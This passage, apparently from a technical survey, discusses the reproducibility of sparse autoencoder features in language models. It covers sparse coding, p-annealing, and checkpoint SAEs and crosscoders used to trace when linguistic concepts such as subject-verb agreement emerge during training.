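Aligned training also works with p-annealing, which makes it relevant to the comparison on the 27 concepts. On Pythia-160m, p-annealing alone left about 73% of the features alive, while adding aligned training kept nearly all of them alive and usually improved reconstruction. The published results for this combination cover reconstruction and live features, but not stability across seeds.

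Brzozowski and Chung criticize an earlier remedy, archetypal SAEs, which only allow decoder directions that are weighted averages of real activations. They argue that these SAEs seemed stable because every run started from the same k-means clusters of activations, not because of the restriction. If so, the comparison never tested what happens when the starting point changes. Paulo and Belrose learned from the GemmaScope developers at Google DeepMind that all the GemmaScope SAEs also started from the same seed, so similarities between them may partly reflect their shared starting weights. Separately, Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get archetypal SAEs to reconstruct text activations competitively.

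### Replacing the encoder with sparse coding

An SAE's encoder has to guess all feature values in a single step. The guesses are often poor, and training then adjusts the decoder directions to fit them. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, do without the encoder. For each activation, they look for the best feature values directly:

$$\min_{z \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - W_{\text{dec}}z - b_{\text{dec}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

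This is sparse coding, a method older than SAEs. For fixed decoder directions, finding the feature values is a convex problem, so an iterative algorithm can't get stuck in a bad local optimum. The L1 penalty still shrinks the values, so the researchers refit only the active features' values without the penalty. They then update the decoder directions, with an additional penalty if two features that are active together point in nearly the same direction.

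Choi and colleagues tested this on two language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160m, and two vision models, with three seeds per setting. On average, matched decoder directions from different runs had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and the values of matched features on the same inputs had a correlation of 0.78. Six types of ordinary SAE averaged about 0.71 and 0.57 on these measures. The improvement over the best ordinary type on each measure was only 1.9% for directions but 13.3% for values. The gain for values is more relevant here because the match score depends on feature values.

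Most of the benefit on Pythia-160m comes from the second fit. Sparse coding alone had an average cosine of only 0.29, and 9,767 of its 12,288 features were dead. Fitting the values again raised the cosine to 0.84 and revived all the dead features, but left 3,191 near-duplicates. The full method had no near-duplicates and a cosine of 0.81. Its main disadvantage is that the algorithm needs many steps for every activation. All four models are also small.

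In artificial data with known directions, methods whose results agreed more across seeds also recovered the true directions better, with a correlation of 0.90. Agreement between runs is therefore useful evidence of accuracy when the true directions are unknown, but not proof, because a method with a strong bias could find the same wrong directions every time.

### Remedies and linguistic concepts

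None of these remedies was tested on word pairs like those for the 27 concepts. In the closest test, Choi and colleagues predicted the label of a text from its single most useful feature, across 113 language tasks. On Pythia-160m, sparse coding and batch-top-k both reached an average AUC of 0.73, and top-k reached 0.72. On GPT-2 Small, sparse coding reached 0.74, and the other two reached 0.75.

Gerasimov and colleagues got a similar result with another way of reducing instability. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features that recurred most often, and trained it briefly. The new SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and reconstructed activations almost as well. Its single-feature accuracy was 0.673, compared with 0.656 for the ordinary SAE. On this evidence, more reproducible features track known concepts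 slightly better at best.

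## Changes during training

Two SAEs can also learn different features because one trained for longer, or because the language model was at a different stage of training. Liu and colleagues held both fixed, training every SAE for 20,000 steps on fully trained Pythia models. Other researchers have applied SAEs to language models at several stages of training to see when features for plurals, word classes or meanings shared between languages appear.

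### How long the SAE trains

In the comparison on the 27 concepts, the learning rate rises to its full value over the first 200 steps, and p-annealing phases in its sparsity penalty over the first 400. These warm-ups take up only 1–2% of training, and the total length of training probably matters more. With 32 of 32,768 features active per token, the average top-k feature is active on about 195,000 of the 200 million training tokens, but a feature for something that occurs once in a million tokens gets only about 200 examples. Verb endings are far too common for this scarcity to be a problem, but it would limit any extension of the test to rare concepts.

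Liu and colleagues give tables of match scores only for the last training step, in both the May 2025 version of their paper and a later one. The scores for Pythia-70m differ a lot between the two versions, although the number of steps, batch size, learning rate and $k$ are the same. The figures for the later version are averages of its 27 published scores.

| Scheme | May 2025 | Later version | Change |
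|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.365 | 0.585 | +0.220 |
| Batch-top-k | 0.331 | 0.568 | +0.237 |
| P-annealing | 0.638 | 0.656 | +0.018 |
| Structured SAE | 0.674 | 0.705 | +0.031 |

The overall order of the four schemes stayed the same, but p-annealing's lead over top-k shrank from 0.27 to 0.07. The order did change on individual concepts. P-annealing clearly beats both fixed-$k$ schemes on all seven concepts listed in the May version's main table, including adjective to "-ly", where batch-top-k scored 0.396. In the later version, batch-top-k scored 0.918 on this concept, the highest of the four schemes.

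Different seeds can't explain a jump of that size, since the later version reports a deviation of only 0.005 for that score. The cause must be something else, such as the training data, the implementation or the scoring. If the scoring changed, the exponential may be responsible, because it can greatly lower the scores of features with large values, and the values of top-k features don't shrink. An unlisted detail moved the fixed-$k$ scores by three times the gap that now separates top-k from p-annealing, so the order of the averages is better supported than the size of any lead.

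### Comparing schemes before training ends

The May version also plots reconstruction error and match scores during SAE training. Reconstruction error, measured on the test words, falls steadily for all four schemes. These curves are useful for following one scheme, but they are hard to compare across schemes before the last step.

A top-k SAE has the same objective throughout training. It has 32 active features per token at both step 10,000 and step 20,000, so stopping early just gives a less trained SAE. P-annealing changes the objective during training by lowering the exponent in the sparsity penalty from 1 to 0.2. If the exponent starts to fall right after the warm-up, it is about 0.6 at step 10,000. The penalty for spreading a total activation of 1 equally over two features is then 1.32 times the penalty for using one feature, compared with 1.74 times at the end. An SAE from the middle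 of this schedule has therefore been trained with a weaker preference for few active features. It may have more active features, which raises the chance that one matches a concept by accident.

A fair comparison at 10,000 steps would need a separate p-annealed SAE whose exponent reaches 0.2 at that step. Batch-top-k would need only a new threshold estimate for each saved SAE, because its fixed threshold comes from the feature values at the end of training.

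Match scores need not rise throughout training, either. A single feature for "accepts" can have a smaller penalty than separate features for the verb and the ending, like the merged feature for French legal texts. If the two directions are perpendicular and of length 1, the separate features have a penalty of 2 at every exponent, while the single feature has a penalty of 1.41 at $p = 1$ and only 1.07 at $p = 0.2$. The advantage of merging therefore grows as the exponent falls. The SAE has too few features to give every form of every verb its own, but it could do so for the most common forms. The general "-s" feature would then be inactive on those forms, and its match score would drop while the objective improved. P-annealing's good final scores suggest that this effect isn't dominant, though its score could still peak before the last step.

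### Separate SAEs for each stage of the language model

The simplest way to follow a language model's training is to train a new SAE on each of several checkpoints (saved copies of the model). Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) did this in *How LLMs Learn* for llm-jp-3-1.8B, a model trained mainly on English and Japanese text. They used six checkpoints, from step 10 to the last step, 988,240. Their top-k SAEs have 32,768 features with 32 active per token, as in the 27-concept test, but take their input from the middle layer instead of the last.

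For each feature, they collected up to 50 of the texts that activated it most. They called a feature English or Japanese if at least 90% of its texts were in that language, and mixed otherwise. They also inspected the first 100 features at each checkpoint by hand to see whether each responded to one token, to a meaning, or to nothing recognizable.

At the earliest checkpoints, most features were mixed-language and responded to seemingly random fragments. English and Japanese features became more common by the middle checkpoints. One feature at step 10,000 responded to "known" in phrases like "also known as", and another to the Japanese word for "equipment". The share of mixed-language features later rose again, but many of them now responded to the same meaning in both languages. In the final model, one feature was active where a text defines a term, and another where it describes the smell,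 colour or state of a substance. Inaba and colleagues conclude that the model learned each language separately before learning how the two correspond, and learned about individual tokens before more abstract meanings.

The language labels alone would not support this conclusion, because "mixed" covers both random and bilingual features. Telling them apart depends on the manual inspection, which Inaba and colleagues acknowledge is subjective. A share estimated from 100 features also has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. The English and Japanese labels are more reliable. A feature whose 50 texts came from the two languages at random would get one of these labels less than once in 100 million cases. The timing is imprecise because the checkpoints jump from about 1% of training (step 10,000) to about 10%.

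If Pythia develops in a similar way, its scores on the translation concepts could rise and later fall. A feature that distinguishes French from German words would match the French-to-German concept well. A feature for a single French word would match it poorly, because it would be active on only one of the 256 words in the list, and a feature for a meaning shared by both languages would not match it at all. A falling score could therefore mean that more of the SAE's features represent shared meanings, even if the model distinguishes the languages as well as before.

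Training a separate SAE at each checkpoint can show how the mix of features changes, but it makes a single feature hard to follow. Even two SAEs trained on the same activations often share fewer than half of their features, so a feature missing from the next checkpoint's SAE may still be present in the model. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by producing a continual series of SAEs, which it uses to study how features form and how their directions drift. In general, starting each SAE from the previous one's weights would help keep feature numbering consistent. It could also preserve old features that a fresh SAE wouldn't learn, so some apparent continuity might come from the starting weights.

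### One set of features for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning a single set of features for several checkpoints at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints to study subject–verb agreement, as in "the keys are" rather than "the keys is". All the checkpoints read the same text, so each token has one activation $x_c$ per checkpoint $c$. The crosscoder computes

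$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^{c}\,x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Bigr), \qquad \hat{x}_c = W_{\text{dec}}^{c}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}^{c} .$$

Each feature has one value for all checkpoints but a separate decoder direction $d_j^{c}$ for each. Apart from a constant that sets the strength of the penalty, training minimizes

$$\sum_c \|x_c - \hat{x}_c\|_2^2 + \sum_c \sum_j z_j\,\|d_j^{c}\|_2 .$$

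If a feature doesn't help reconstruct an early checkpoint, the penalty pushes its decoder vector for that checkpoint towards length zero. Comparing the lengths across checkpoints therefore gives a first indication of when a feature appears. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is the length at the later one divided by the sum of both lengths. A feature with length 0.2 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.8 at the later one has a relative norm of 0.8, so it belongs mostly to the later checkpoint.

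This measure can make an old concept look new. Suppose a concept is present at both checkpoints. One shared feature with the value $v$ and two decoder directions of length 1 has a penalty of $2v$. Two separate features with the same value, each with a decoder direction of length 1 at only one checkpoint, have the same total penalty, $v + v$, and reconstruct the activations equally well. If the crosscoder learns the separate features, the relative norms would suggest that one feature disappeared and another emerged. The limited number of features somewhat favors sharing, but the penalty does not. Checking whether a "lost" and a "new" feature are active on the same tokens would reveal such duplicates.

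To find which features matter for agreement, Bayazit and colleagues also measured what happens when a feature is set to zero. Suppose that after the text "The keys", a model gives "are" a probability of 0.08 and "is" 0.02. The log-probability of the wrong word minus that of the right one is about −1.39. If setting a feature to zero makes both probabilities 0.05, the difference rises to 0, so the feature's indirect effect is 1.39. They estimated these effects from gradients, then divided the absolute effect at each checkpoint by the sum of absolute effects over all checkpoints to get the relative indirect effect, or RelIE. For example, effects of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5 at three checkpoints give RelIEs of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The negative effect means that the feature makes the wrong verb more likely at the final checkpoint, but RelIE doesn't show this because it uses absolute values.

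### When agreement features appear

Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints around large changes in agreement accuracy or in the middle layer's activations. They measured accuracy with pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they are grammatical.

| Model | Checkpoints, by training tokens | Change in agreement accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion | from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion |
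| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion | first rise at 2 billion, mostly level after 33 billion |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion | jump at 6 billion, level after 55 billion |

Pythia-1B learned most of what the test measures in the first 1.4% of its training. It learned agreement with irregular plurals by about 1 billion tokens, and harder cases where a distracting clause separates subject and verb by about 4 billion. BLOOM, a multilingual model, improved by different amounts in different languages, such as English and Arabic. In OLMo and BLOOM, the activations kept changing long after accuracy levelled off.

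The crosscoders have 16,384 features and trained on 400 million tokens from each model's own training data. For each checkpoint, Bayazit and colleagues selected the ten features with the largest indirect effects and described them from the texts that activate them most. These are some of the features for Pythia-1B, with their RelIE at each checkpoint:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
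|---|---|---|---|
| the ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| the singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The examples fit the progression that Inaba and colleagues found in their bilingual model. The features that matter early in training respond to particular words or endings, and those that matter later respond to whole classes of words. Some features are close to the 27 test concepts. Features for plural nouns that name people resemble the noun-to-plural concept, and features for nouns formed from verbs resemble the "-tion" and "-ment" concepts.

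A high RelIE at one checkpoint doesn't show that the feature first appeared there. Pythia almost certainly still represented the word "woman" at 4 billion tokens, rather than forgetting it after 1 billion and relearning it later. Other features probably had most of the effect on agreement at that checkpoint. Similarly, the model may have represented prepositions well before it used them to choose between singular and plural verbs. RelIE can only show when a feature became important for one task, and only to within the interval between checkpoints. A feature first found to be important at 4 billion tokens could have become so at any point after 1 billion.

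Replacing the activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions usually raised the model's prediction loss by less than 0.2, even at early checkpoints, and this held across three seeds. The early results are reassuring because SAEs do poorly on models with random weights. But the crosscoders could reconstruct activations well in every run without always learning the same "-ists" or "woman" feature.

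Match scores would change as the features became more general. The noun-to-plural list has 100 singular and 100 plural words. If 20 of the plurals were nouns for people, and a feature was equally active on those 20 words and no others, its correlation with a two-valued probe output would be 0.33. A feature equally active on all 100 plurals, and on no singulars, would score 1. The match score for this concept could therefore rise during the language model's training even if the direction that separates singular from plural was there from the start.

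### What a changed score can mean

Suppose a new SAE is trained at each checkpoint, and the match score for past tense rises from 0.3 at one checkpoint to 0.7 at a later one. The model may have learned the past tense in between, but the concept direction may also have rotated, or the later SAE may have fitted the activations in a way that gives the concept its own feature.

| Explanation | Probe accuracy on new words | Old and new concept directions | Further check |
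|---|---|---|---|
| New concept direction | rises from near chance | no clear direction at first | differences between word pairs become parallel |
| Rotated direction | high at both checkpoints | far apart | the old SAE does worse on the new activations |
| Different SAE fit | high at both checkpoints | close together | other seeds at one checkpoint give similarly different scores |

Rotation matters most when researchers reuse an old SAE. Suppose past tense moves an activation by 1 in one direction and present tense moves it by 1 in the opposite direction, while other differences between words add random variation with a standard deviation of 1 along every direction. A feature aligned with the tense direction has a correlation of 0.71 with the tense, ignoring the ReLU and the exponential. If the tense direction rotates by 60 degrees and the feature stays the same, the correlation falls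 to 0.45, and at 90 degrees it is zero. If all the activations rotate together, a new SAE can rotate its weights to match without changing the reconstruction error or the penalty, so it could get exactly the old score. Rotation should affect a new SAE only if the concept rotates relative to other directions.

Differences in fit are a particular problem for single concepts. A change of up to about 0.11 could easily be due to the seeds, given top-k's typical spread on Pythia-70m and three SAEs per checkpoint. The length of the activations can also affect the fit. If all activations double in length, the squared error of an equally good reconstruction quadruples but an L1 penalty only doubles, so the same $\lambda$ enforces less sparsity. Inaba and colleagues avoided this by scaling every activation to length 1 and fixing the number of active features. A p-annealed SAE with the same initial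 $\lambda$ at every checkpoint has this problem unless the activations are rescaled first.

A crosscoder removes the differences between separately trained SAEs, but its match scores can make an early model appear to have a concept it hasn't learned. The crosscoder's feature values combine information from all checkpoints, so a past-tense feature can be active on the right words even if only the final model recognizes them. A probe trained on the earliest activations may still reproduce the labels of its training words, and the feature would then correlate strongly with that probe.
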